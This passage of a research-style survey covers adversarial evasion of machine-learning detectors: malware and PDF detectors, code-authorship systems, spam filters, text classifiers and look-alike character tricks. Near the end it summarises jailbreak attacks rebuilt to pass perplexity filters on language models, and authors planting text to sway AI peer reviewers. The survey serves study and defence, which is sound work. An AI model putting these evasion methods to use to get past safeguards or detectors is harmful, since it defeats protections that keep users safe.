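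Size is a weak limit on the attacker because the defender sees only the finished file and doesn't know how much it has grown. *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of attacks on Windows malware detectors, tested a rule that flagged every file more than 30% larger than the median malware file. The rule caught 25% of the attacked files but also flagged 11.3% of harmless ones, because program sizes vary widely.

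Preserving a program's function doesn't guarantee that a change will help it evade detection. Malware authors often use *packing*, which compresses or encrypts a program and restores it when it runs. When Demetrio and colleagues packed 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless programs with a common tool, both detectors gave the harmless programs higher malware scores, while scores for the malicious ones barely changed. In *PhantomCall*, standard packing and protection tools got at most 3.8% of malware past MalConv and another detector.

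### Why strict grammar doesn't protect source code

Source code has less room for hidden additions. A compiler ignores comments and spacing, but a single syntax error can make it reject the whole program, and a person reading the code might notice pointless statements. Attackers therefore mostly replace existing code, for example by swapping one kind of loop for another. This lowers some feature values and raises others, so the add-only rule doesn't apply.

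Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, attacked two systems that identify programmers by their coding style. They used 1,632 files from a contest in which 204 people had each solved the same eight problems. The attack could combine 36 kinds of rewriting but could not add junk code or change the layout. It reduced the systems' accuracy from about 90% and 88% to about 1%.

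Most of the changed files differed from the originals by fewer than five lines, out of an average of 74. For one of the systems, those lines usually altered about half of the features. Fifteen people with a background in computing could tell changed files from originals only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The grammar of a programming language is much stricter than the PDF format, but it didn't protect these systems. The grammar still lets programmers write the same program in many ways, and the systems identified authors by those choices. A format therefore constrains an attacker less when the detector measures features that the format leaves free to vary.

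### How researchers check that a program still works

Li and colleagues express the requirement as an *oracle*, a function that returns "true" exactly when two files have the same functionality. No program can do this for every pair of files. If one could, it could determine whether any program P ever finishes, by comparing "run P without showing its output, then print 1" with "print 1". The two are equivalent only if P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program finishes.

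Researchers can still show that particular changes are safe. If a program never reads or executes the added bytes, they can't affect what it does. Demetrio and colleagues relied on this argument and ran no sandbox tests. Others rely on expert judgement or automated tests.

The weakest tests of whether a changed program still works only inspect the file. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that 27.0% of attacks on its Windows malware detector both succeeded and preserved the program's function. That figure is the 29.3% attack success rate multiplied by the 92.4% of files that passed structural checks. None of the listed checks runs the program, so the figure shows only how many evasive files had a valid format.

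In Android studies, researchers often check that a changed app installs. Scano and colleagues point out that these checks usually cover only a few apps, often by hand, and that installing an app doesn't execute it. In their own repeat of the 2020 experiment, the apps installed correctly and then crashed.

Running the program on known inputs is a better test, but it covers only those inputs. Quiring and colleagues ran every changed program on the contest's test files and found no difference in the output. Yet one of their rewrites stores text in a fixed space for 1,000 characters where the original program allowed any length, so the new program stops working like the old one when someone enters a longer text.

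Some programs behave differently from one sandbox run to the next. Xu and colleagues ran each of their 500 original files ten times and compared the network requests. Even with the most consistent recording method, the requests matched a file's usual pattern in only 95% of runs on average, and in only half of the runs for the least consistent file. A test that required an exact match would therefore reject many unchanged files.

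*PhantomCall* allows for this variation. Its researchers ran each original program twice and the changed version once, and recorded the sequence of Windows functions that each run called. They then measured the difference between two runs as

(fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other) ÷ (length of the longer sequence)

If one run makes 100 calls and another makes the same calls in the same order but leaves out five, the difference is 0.05. The changed program passes if it differs from the original by less than a threshold, set so that 99.5% of the original programs differ by no more than that between their own runs. Because the researchers used one threshold for a whole group of programs, a program that normally behaves consistently could change noticeably and still pass if others in the group vary a lot between runs.

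Some malware also waits when it detects a sandbox. If both versions do this, they look identical. *PhantomCall* partly avoids the problem by leaving out programs that made fewer than 20 calls in either original run, so its results don't cover those programs.

### How often changed programs break

The attack in *PhantomCall* adds small functions that run but are meant to have no effect. On Windows malware collected in 2025, its best version evaded three detectors in 85% to 100% of attempts. Of the 1,706 programs tested, 147 (8.6%) failed the sandbox check. Of these, 64 behaved too differently from the original, and the other 83 made fewer than 20 calls, which suggests that many stopped early.

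For two of the three detectors, the main cause of failure was data stored after the last section. Some malware reads such data from a fixed position in its own file, and adding a section moves the data. Even an attack that only adds content can therefore break a program. Demetrio and colleagues also added sections to files, and the same problem may have affected some of them unnoticed, because the researchers had no sandbox to test them in.

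Broken programs can lower an attack's success rate. Against MalConv, the attack evaded detection more than 99% of the time, but only 86% to 87% of the evasive programs that the researchers tested kept their original behaviour. If the tested programs were representative, the attack produced working, undetected malware in about 86% of cases.

*Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors that analyse a program's recorded behaviour, reports a similar failure rate. It ran the original and changed malware five times each and found that the function survived in 89% of cases, whereas an earlier study of the same kind of attack had reported 100%. Both recent failure rates are much lower than in the repeat of the Android experiment, where 18 of 50 apps lost their original behaviour even after repairs. Some older methods did worse still, and *FGAM* (2023) reports that a method it considered as a baseline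 produced malware that no longer worked.

The PDF experiment can't provide a comparable rate because its search discarded broken files. A real attacker could do the same by testing each program before sending it, so a failure rate of one in ten would hardly stop them, though it matters to a researcher who reports a success rate.

### How defenders can use the constraint

If attackers can only add content and no feature can fall, a defender can train a detector whose score never falls when a feature rises. Then x′ ≥ x guarantees g(x′) ≥ g(x), so no addition can help the attacker. For a linear detector, this means having no negative weights. The six-word spam filter would have to ignore "meeting", "regards" and "agenda", so it would block more legitimate messages that contain "free".

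This guarantee fails if the attacker can also remove things, as Xu and colleagues' search program did. The defender then needs features that malware can't do without. The PDF detectors relied on incidental features instead. Most malicious files in PDFrate's training data had no fonts, because their authors hadn't bothered to include text. Inserting ordinary pages into one malicious file raised its font count from 0 to 70 and lowered its score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5. The font count contributed most to the drop.

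Xu and colleagues suspect that all the features of both detectors have this weakness, and recommend features based on a deeper analysis of what a file does. Demetrio and colleagues' attack would not work on a detector that monitors running programs, because the added content never executes. However, *Tarallo* shows that attackers can target those detectors too, so monitoring behaviour makes evasion harder but not impossible.

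Another approach is to remove irrelevant content before classification. The detector then classifies N(z) instead of z, where N is the cleaning step. An attack T has no effect if N(T(z)) = N(z), meaning cleaning removes everything the attacker changed. The defender has an advantage because the cleaned copy doesn't have to run and only has to contain enough evidence to classify the program.

Cleaning can also remove useful evidence. Quiring and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise programmers by the layout of their code alone, and it identified 27.5% of them. After an automatic formatting tool gave all the files the same layout, the classifier identified 4.5%. Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, in *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, propose a more general way to clean source code, to counter attackers who can make any number of changes that preserve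 the code's meaning.

Cleaning works only if the tool can identify what is irrelevant. The bytes after a program's last section may be padding, but they may also be data the malware needs. A tool that deletes code that can never run would leave the functions *PhantomCall* adds, because those do run. Identifying that they have no effect is another version of the equivalence problem, which no tool can solve in every case.

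*PhantomCall* also looked for traces of the attack. Flagging every program with executable code outside the usual section caught all the attacked files, but also 9.5% of harmless programs. A narrower rule caught 99.9% of attacked files and flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones. But that rule caught only 10.5% of attacked files when the added functions were connected differently.

Limits on added content help the defender more when the detector's design takes them into account. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) tested a detector that examines files in chunks and can issue robustness certificates. It classified 93.8% of attacked files correctly when the attacker could add content up to twice the file's original size. Smaller chunks generally made evasion harder, because the attacker had to influence more of them.

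## What must stay intact for changed text to be readable?

One misplaced byte can stop a program from running, but most people can easily read "fr33 pr1ze". An attacker therefore has more freedom to change text than to change a program. The limit on changes to text is also harder to define, because it depends on the reader. A spam message works only if the recipient still understands the offer and is willing to act on it.

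### Why innocent words cost a spammer so little

Each sales word that the spammer misspells or replaces makes the pitch harder to follow, and enough of these changes destroy it. But readability hardly limits how many innocent words the spammer can add, because they can go below the pitch, where the recipient can ignore them and still be persuaded.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to each message to get half of the blocked spam through. They tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both trained on Hotmail messages. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already using them as padding. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With the best word list for each filter, a spammer with no access to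 the filter needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. A spammer who could send more than 60,000 trial messages could find stronger words, and needed only 29 against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy.

A long list of unrelated words might give the spammer away, but Lowd and Meek point out that the spammer could search the web for ordinary paragraphs containing the same words. In their test, the attacks cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to almost 100%. The only remedy they found was frequent retraining. After retraining on attacked messages, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had originally. But the retrained filters were tested against the same word lists, so this defence works only if the filter's owner retrains faster than spammers find new words.

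*A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) also found in tests that disguising words had a limited effect, while adding or substituting words reduced accuracy sharply. The defence described in the previous section, from *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), removes the problem of added words by giving the filter no negative weights, so the spammer has to change the sales pitch itself.

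### How readability becomes a constraint

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sorted the requirements that researchers place on changed text into four groups, which they illustrated with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, and replacing "compare" with "compares" breaks the grammar. Heavy misspelling leaves too little overlap with the original characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect someone has altered the line.

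An attack program may have to check thousands of candidate texts, so it uses calculations in place of a reader. If z is the original text and z′ the changed one, the program might require that

- the number of changed words is at most k
- cos(e(z), e(z′)) ≥ s
- z′ has no more grammar errors than z
- PPL(z′) ≤ γ

The function e gives a *sentence embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Training makes these lists similar for texts with similar meanings. The program compares two lists u and v by their cosine similarity, u·v/(‖u‖₂‖v‖₂), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25 = 0.96.

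A minimum cosine similarity is also a distance bound. If the vectors u and v have length 1, then ‖u − v‖₂² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so a minimum similarity of 0.98 is the same as a maximum ℓ2 distance of 0.2. This distance is measured in a feature space meant to reflect meaning, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

PPL stands for *perplexity*, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it, the perplexity of a text with n words is

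PPL = [1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁)]^(1/(n−1))

where P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second word after seeing the first. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 1/10 to each of the four steps from one word to the next in "please send me the report". The perplexity is (10 × 10 × 10 × 10)^(1/4) = 10. Replacing "send" with "dispatch" changes the steps into and out of that word. If their probabilities each fall to 1/1,000, the perplexity rises to (1,000 × 1,000 × 10 × 10)^(1/4) = 100.

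In a longer text of 40 steps, where the other 38 still have a probability of 1/10, the same two unlikely steps raise the perplexity only from 10 to about 12.6. A spammer can therefore get a garbled pitch past a perplexity limit applied to the whole message by padding it with ordinary paragraphs. A defender can avoid this by calculating perplexity separately for each short stretch of text.

### What happened under stricter constraints

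Morris and colleagues examined two published attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with synonyms until a classifier's output changes. Both attacks were supposed to preserve meaning and grammar. The classifiers labelled film and business reviews as positive or negative.

For each attack and set of reviews, the researchers took 100 texts that had fooled the classifier and had paid workers rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each text received ten ratings. The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both well below the 4 ("agree") that the researchers thought an attack should reach. In one example, an attack changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which reverses the opinion. According to LanguageTool, a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more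 errors than the originals.

The researchers then used human ratings to set stricter limits. TextFooler had accepted replacement words with a similarity to the original of only 0.5. People generally agreed that the meaning survived when the similarity was at least 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole passages. With these limits and the grammar checker in place, TextFooler's search rarely succeeded against BERT, a widely used language model from Google:

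| Reviews | Original limits | All stricter limits | Without word similarity | Without passage similarity | Without grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, whole reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Businesses | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Films, single sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |

The word limit made the most difference, and the grammar checker made very little. Under the stricter limits, average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. A better search recovered little of the lost success. On the single sentences, GeneticAttack's search method raised the success rate only from 10.6% to 12.0%, while sending over 160 times as many queries to the classifier.

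Much of the original success therefore came from changes that readers would not accept as having the same meaning. But the limit of 0.98 is inexact, because when ten people rated the same pair of texts, typically only five or six chose the most popular answer. The wording of the question also affects the ratings. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

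### What 378 readers noticed

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger study with 378 adults recruited through universities, social networks and a paid survey site. They tested nine attacks that replace words. Each text was a review of up to 50 words that had fooled a classifier.

Each participant first read five altered and five original texts in random order. They labelled each text as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts and had to find the changed words, knowing how many there were. Finally, they compared those four texts with the originals.

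| Judgement | Altered texts | Original texts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants gave the correct label | 71.9% | 88.8% |
| Participants thought a computer had altered the text | 60.3% | 21.4% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 2.60 | 3.44 |

Participants also found 52% of the changed words when they knew how many to look for. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that many of these attacks would fail wherever a person checks the text. They stress that participants mislabelled 28% of the altered texts, but this exaggerates the attacks' effect, since people also mislabelled 11% of the originals, a difference of about 17 percentage points.

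For two of the attacks, participants chose the right label only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. For four others, including TextFooler, they did so 84% to 88% of the time, which was not significantly different from their accuracy on the original texts. This can be consistent with TextFooler's poor ratings in the earlier study because the two studies measured different things. A review can lose some of its exact meaning and still be clearly negative. Similarly, a spammer needs to preserve the offer, so requiring changed text to keep its full meaning may be stricter than what the spammer needs.

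The figures for suspicion are close to those of Morris and colleagues, whose raters thought a computer had altered 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the originals. Both groups of readers knew that some texts had been altered, and people reading their own mail would probably notice less. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included texts with up to 40% of their words changed, and participants found heavily changed texts more suspicious. An attacker who changed fewer words would presumably arouse less suspicion.

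### Do automatic scores agree with readers?

Grammar checkers are a poor substitute for human readers when judging altered text. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, people said that the attack had introduced grammar errors in 40.6% of cases, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts. They also report that grammar errors did not make readers more suspicious. That conclusion is doubtful because the questionnaire asked whether a text *respected* the rules of grammar, and the published figures can be interpreted as showing the opposite.

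The evidence is mixed on whether automatic similarity scores match human judgment. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), automatic scores for similarity and acceptability agreed with crowdworkers' judgments of three attacks, based on 50 texts from each. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) found no strong correlation between two similarity scores and human ratings. The highest automatic scores usually went to an attack that inserted a sentence without changing the rest of the text. Matching human judgments of single texts, which a constraint requires during an attack, is harder than matching the average for each of three attacks.

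Some of the awkwardness may come from limiting attackers to swapping single words. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people attacked a classifier under that limit, and other people judged their altered texts about as natural as those from automated attacks.

Language models can now rewrite whole sentences, so attackers no longer have to work this way. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), four human judges found that attack texts written by a language model read naturally and kept the original meaning. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) tested sentences rewritten to be hard to translate. On automatic metrics, they scored as natural as the originals or slightly better, but human annotators rated them somewhat less natural. The evidence is still thin, but the low success rates under Morris and colleagues'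 stricter limits probably underestimate what an attacker can do today.

### Text that only looks unchanged

A computer stores text as a sequence of character codes, and different sequences can look the same on a screen. For example, the Latin letter A and the Cyrillic letter А have different codes. If a spammer replaces one letter in each of the words "free", "prize" and "click" with a look-alike, the six-word filter from earlier no longer finds those words. The message's score falls from 3.3 to −1.0, and the filter lets it through.

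The attack changes three words in the feature vector, but the recipient sees the same advertisement. With the earlier penalty of 3 for removing a sales word, this attack would have a total penalty of 9 even though it does no harm to the pitch. Distance can also understate a change in meaning, since replacing "hardly" with "just" changes one word but reverses a review.

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to change a text's character codes without changing the visible text: look-alike characters, invisible characters, codes that change the order characters appear in, and codes that delete neighbouring characters. They allowed up to five changes per text.

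Look-alike characters, reordering and deletion reduced the performance of IBM's toxic-comment classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on it, perhaps because the program that prepares its input discards them. Against another model, the attacks with ten changes worked about as well as five earlier methods that make visible changes. The researchers could have allowed many more changes without altering the text's appearance, so they did not set the limit of five changes to keep the text readable.

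This is an example of Quiring's semantic gap. How well the attack works depends on the software that displays the text. Some fonts show characters that are normally invisible, and copying a passage usually leaves out deleted characters.

*Fall of Giants* (2021) describes real phishing emails from 2018 that got past Microsoft's protections by hiding invisible characters inside web addresses. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), Salman, Islam and colleagues sent altered messages to real phones and kept only the changes that survived the mobile network intact. All of the messaging apps, online spam-checking services and public models they tested were vulnerable to altered spam. Training their own filters on altered messages helped against similar changes but left a large gap in protection against look-alikes.

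A defender can stop most of these attacks by making the classifier work from the visible text. Boucher and colleagues turned each text into an image and used text-recognition software to read it back. This is a cleaning step like those in the previous section, because it removes anything that doesn't affect the image. In a translation test, it stopped all attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. It also lowered the translation score for unaltered text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread that text.

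Deleting unusual characters is simpler, and in many applications invisible ones can be removed without harm. Look-alikes are harder to handle, since Cyrillic letters are normal in a Russian message and a complete list of look-alikes would be enormous. Once the cleaning works, the spammer can only make changes that the recipient can see, but people tolerate many of these too. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) replaced characters with visually similar ones and found that language models did much worse, while human readers were affected mildly or not at all.

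### When no person reads the input

A jailbreak prompt has no recipient to persuade, so it can be nonsense as long as the language model produces the forbidden answer. These attacks have no natural readability requirement, just as they have no natural distance bound. Automated peer review, the subject of *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), is an intermediate case. A language model assesses a paper that people may also read, so an author who plants text to influence the model has to keep it from looking odd.

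The operator of a language model can impose a readability requirement by rejecting prompts with high perplexity. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, use such a filter to define what an attacker may do. Their language model is a table of how often one *token*, a word or part of a word, follows another in a huge collection of text. The probability of a token is

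P(w₂ | w₁) = (number of times w₂ follows w₁) ÷ (number of times w₁ occurs)

with one added to the count of each pair, so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero. The filter calculates perplexity over every stretch of eight tokens, which prevents an attacker from hiding nonsense in a long, ordinary prompt.

The researchers set the perplexity limit at 38,276 so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. The filter therefore rejects only very strange sequences, but it almost completely stopped the two attacks that produce the least natural text. Those attacks had not been designed to pass the filter. The researchers then changed all five attacks in their test to search only among prompts that would pass.

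They tested these attacks with 300 harmful requests on ten open models released in 2023 and 2024. The strongest attack succeeded for 89% of requests on average without the filter and for 82% with it. Attacks designed from the start to produce fluent text lost little or nothing to the filter, but even with it they succeeded far less often, averaging between 10% and 19%. These rates come from older models and are not a guide to how current ones would do.

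A stricter limit had a larger effect. In a smaller test on Meta's Llama 2, the strongest attack succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% with the original limit. When the researchers lowered the limit so that it rejected about 5% of ordinary text, the attack succeeded at most about 25% of the time. That may be too much ordinary text for a public service to reject.

Boreiko and colleagues also tried filters that used Llama 2 itself to calculate perplexity. The attack still succeeded 62% of the time but needed about 4.5 times as much computation. They warn that such a filter can look more secure than it is, because a tester with limited computation may stop before finding the attacks that work. The extra computation would be an obstacle for some attackers, but that depends on their resources and has little to do with how readable the prompt is.

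Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of readability. The filter rejected 0.3% of the harmful requests in English, but 29% of their German translations and 69% of the Finnish ones. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean. The Finnish requests were presumably as clear to Finnish readers as the English ones were to English readers, but the filter's collection of text was officially English only. Text can also have low perplexity without making sense. For instance, a model based only on pairs of words will assign low perplexity to a meaningless string of common pairs. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) argues that perplexity can be gamed even when it is used to compare text generators, and that researchers need other measures alongside it.

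## Does protection within a feature-space limit hold against realistic attacks?

Defenders often make a detector harder to evade by adding attacked inputs to its training data, which is called *adversarial training*. McFadden and colleagues count it among the few defences against malware evasion that have consistently worked in tests. The attacked inputs can be working files or altered feature vectors, which are much faster to produce. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022), altering the vector of a Windows program took 0.002 seconds, while producing a changed program that still worked took 45 seconds.

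The usual form of adversarial training relies on a feature-space limit:

choose θ to minimise the average, over training samples, of max L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ d_max

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the change to the vector and y for the correct label. The loss L grows as the prediction gets worse. The maximum is the loss under the worst attack within the limit, and training adjusts θ to reduce that loss.

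If this training succeeded completely, the model would label every vector within d_max correctly, including those that belong to working files, so the defender wouldn't need to know which ones they are. In practice, a real attack may move the vector further than d_max, as the added blocks of code did with Sec-SVM. The model may also still mislabel some vectors within d_max, because training uses only the attacks that its search finds.

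### PDF detectors trained on vectors and on files

In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) trained PDF malware detectors in both ways, then attacked them with EvadeML, the search program that Xu and colleagues had used on PDF files.

In each round of training, the researchers attacked malicious training samples, added the results to the training data and retrained the detector. They stopped after a set number of rounds or when the attack found nothing new. One version used EvadeML on 40 files. The other altered feature vectors directly and penalized the squared ℓ2 distance instead of setting a fixed limit on it. For features that are 0 or 1, this squared distance is the number of features changed.

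For each detector, the table shows how many of 100 other malicious files EvadeML failed to get past it. SL2013 is the 6,087-feature detector that Xu and colleagues had attacked, and Hidost here is a newer version with 961 features. Both classify files by their structure, while PDFRate relies mainly on content.

| Detector | No extra training | Trained on altered vectors | Trained on EvadeML's files |
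|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 98 |
| PDFRate | 2 | 100 | 96 |
| PDFRate, features reduced to 0 or 1 | 100 | 100 | Not needed |

The 16 in the first row corrects an earlier result. Xu and colleagues had reported that every file evaded this detector, but Tong and colleagues found that a bug had made EvadeML use the wrong feature vectors.

For the two structural detectors, training on feature vectors yielded about 58% and 71% of the improvement that training on real files did. For PDFRate, it worked slightly better than training on real files, so the benefit depends heavily on the choice of features. The vector-trained versions of Hidost and PDFRate also caught noticeably fewer ordinary malicious files at settings that flag very few harmless ones.

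### Features the attacker has to keep

Part of the problem was that the simulated attacker could delete anything, including the script that does the damage. Tong and colleagues therefore looked for *conserved features*, which can't be changed individually without destroying the malicious function. One example is the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file. They found 8 such features in SL2013, 7 in Hidost and 4 in the 0-or-1 version of PDFRate.

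They then repeated the training on vectors with one more constraint:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every conserved feature i

This raised the number of files that failed to evade detection from 62 to 87 for SL2013 and from 70 to 100 for Hidost. The detectors also did better on ordinary files than they did after unconstrained training on vectors. This is probably because an unconstrained attacker can delete the script, which produces vectors that are actually harmless. Training then labels these vectors malicious, which makes the detector more likely to flag ordinary documents.

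Ordinary feature selection doesn't reliably find conserved features. When the researchers used a standard statistical method to choose the eight features most useful for classification, only three were conserved. Many features that distinguish malware well are incidental, such as a missing author name. Conserved features can also be common in harmless files. A detector that used only SL2013's eight conserved features stopped all of EvadeML's attacks, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a setting that flagged 4% of harmless files.

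Choosing the features by hand is risky too. When the researchers fixed only the features related to JavaScript, as an expert might, SL2013 stopped all 100 files but Hidost stopped only 53.

Detectors trained on the real files EvadeML produced often failed against five other attacks the researchers tried. Most of them caught none of the samples from an attack called MalGAN, while detectors trained on vectors with conserved features fixed caught them all. But MalGAN produces only vectors, which favours detectors trained on vectors. Better evidence comes from an attack on real files that wrote keywords in a notation PDFRate's feature mapping could not read. PDFRate stopped 30% of these files after training on EvadeML's files and 100% after training on vectors. The attack also hid the conserved features, and a detector that used only those features caught none of the files.

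A classifier trained on one realistic attack may therefore learn only patterns specific to that attack. The tests covered one file type and used only SVMs, so they don't show how often this happens with other file types or models.

### Text, network traffic and Windows programs

Dyrmishi and colleagues made the same comparison in three fields. For text, the unrealistic training attack replaced single characters, as in "pKorly executed comedy", and the realistic one was TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms. For network traffic, the unrealistic attack was standard projected gradient descent (PGD), and the realistic one was FENCE, which follows the rules that link features. For Windows malware, they compared PGD with AIMED, which edits real programs and runs them in a sandbox.

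The table gives the share of attacked inputs that each model still classified correctly when the realistic attack was used against it.

| Task | No extra training | Trained on unrealistic attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Traffic from the Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
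| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

More unrealistic examples did not help. Four times as many left the malware result unchanged and brought no lasting gain for text.

To explain the differences, the researchers compared where the attacks moved each input. They measured whether two attacks moved it in the same direction, using cosine similarity, and how far each went:

aggressiveness = (distance moved) ÷ (distance to the nearest correctly classified sample of the target class)

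In the botnet data, PGD's vectors always broke the rules of network traffic, but they pointed almost the same way as FENCE's, with a similarity of 0.88 for Neris. Both attacks also changed the number of bytes sent through a particular port more than any other feature. Training against PGD therefore covered the weakness that FENCE exploited. This result shows that breaking the rules did no harm in training, but because FENCE itself works on vectors, it doesn't show that the detector would stop a working botnet.

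In the malware data, the similarity was only 0.39. AIMED had an average aggressiveness of 42, compared with about 0.02 for PGD, so its programs were far outside the region that training had covered. The published figures for the spread look garbled, and a few extreme programs may account for much of the average. But the researchers confirm that the largest distance PGD reached was much smaller than AIMED's.

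A third training attack on the malware detector satisfied every specified rule for the features. Training on its examples left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly lower than with no extra training. This attack also made very small changes, so its examples did not resemble AIMED's even though they followed the rules. The experiment leaves open whether a much looser limit would have helped.

The text attacks were similar in direction and distance, but TextFooler's examples were more spread out, which suggests that the character changes left some areas uncovered. The labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" fit less well here, because spammers do misspell words, and Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler often changed a text's meaning. The comparison may therefore reflect differences between two kinds of editing more than differences in realism.

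### Newer malware, the same mismatch

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested a more modern Windows detector on malware from 2024. The detector converts each program into an image, and its owner updates it every month with a few hundred new samples. One attack altered the vectors directly and could change every pixel by up to 8/255. Another, MalGuise, modified real programs by rearranging function calls and adding code with no effect.

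| Extra training | Success of vector attack | Success of attack on real programs | Ordinary malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| On altered vectors | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| On changed programs | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

The fall from 12.9% to 10.2% is too small to mean much, because both rates varied by 7 to 9 percentage points between months. Training on vectors gave little or no protection against changed programs and made the detector clearly worse at its normal task. It also did not protect against larger changes to the vectors. After training with a limit of 2/255, the vector attack still succeeded 76% of the time at 8/255.

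Li and colleagues advise defenders to choose their training according to the attack they expect. For this detector, training on changed programs seems the better choice, since an image altered in every pixel is unlikely to correspond to a program that runs. Training took about three times as long in total as it did for the undefended detector.

Many researchers still test only on feature vectors. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) does this for Android malware, citing controlled evaluation as one reason. An Android competition described in *DeepTrust* (2025) has separate tracks for attacks on feature vectors and attacks on apps, which makes it harder to confuse protection against one with protection against the other.

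### Adding rules between features

A defender who can't produce working files can still make the vectors more realistic by adding rules to the feasible set:

d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, and x′ satisfies every rule

One rule for network traffic is that total bytes equal the number of connections times the average bytes per connection. If 10 connections carry 2,000 bytes, the average is 200. An attacker who raises the total to 5,000 without adding connections must also raise the average to 500.

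Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, handle such rules by grouping features that depend on each other into families. Each family has one representative feature, and the attack repeats these steps:

1. Find the feature with the largest gradient.
2. If it belongs to a family, change the representative feature and recalculate the others from it.
3. If the new vector is further than d_max from the original, halve the change until it fits.
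4. Stop when the classifier labels the vector harmless or the steps run out.

In their example, four features must add up to 1, as shares of a whole do. The values 0.2, 0.13, 0.33 and 0.34 satisfy this rule. Raising the first to 0.5 and the last to 0.4 breaks it, because the total becomes 1.36.

FENCE was tested on a botnet detector, with an attacker who could add traffic but not remove any. Without an attack, the detector had a 98% chance of ranking a random botnet sample as more suspicious than a random harmless one. That chance fell to 93% at an ℓ2 distance of 8, 77% at 10 and 12% at 12. In practical terms, the attack never needed more than 12 extra connections above a distance of 10, which a botnet could easily add.

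### Learning the rules from data

Someone has to write FENCE's rules for each application, but *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts its rules from a data set automatically. These rules are *denial constraints*, each of which lists conditions that can't all be true at once. In phishing data, for example, a page can't have 100% empty links and 20% links to other websites, because a link that leads nowhere can't lead to another site. The method allows a few exceptions to each rule because real data contains errors.

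CaFA first uses gradients to find a vector that fools the classifier. It then uses a logic solver to adjust the vector until it satisfies the rules, while trying to preserve the misclassification. It measures the attacker's effort by combining the number of changed features with the size of the largest change, after putting the features on a common scale. Unlike Lowd and Meek's cost function, this measure doesn't require anyone to set a weight for each feature. But it can't distinguish a feature that is hard to change from an easy one with a similar range of values.

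In a phishing test, Ben-Tov and colleagues turned CaFA's vectors into real pages more successfully than vectors from earlier attacks. The rules are only an approximation, because a data set can lack examples that would show that a rule is false, and it will not contain rules that no feature captures.

### Do rules stop attacks?

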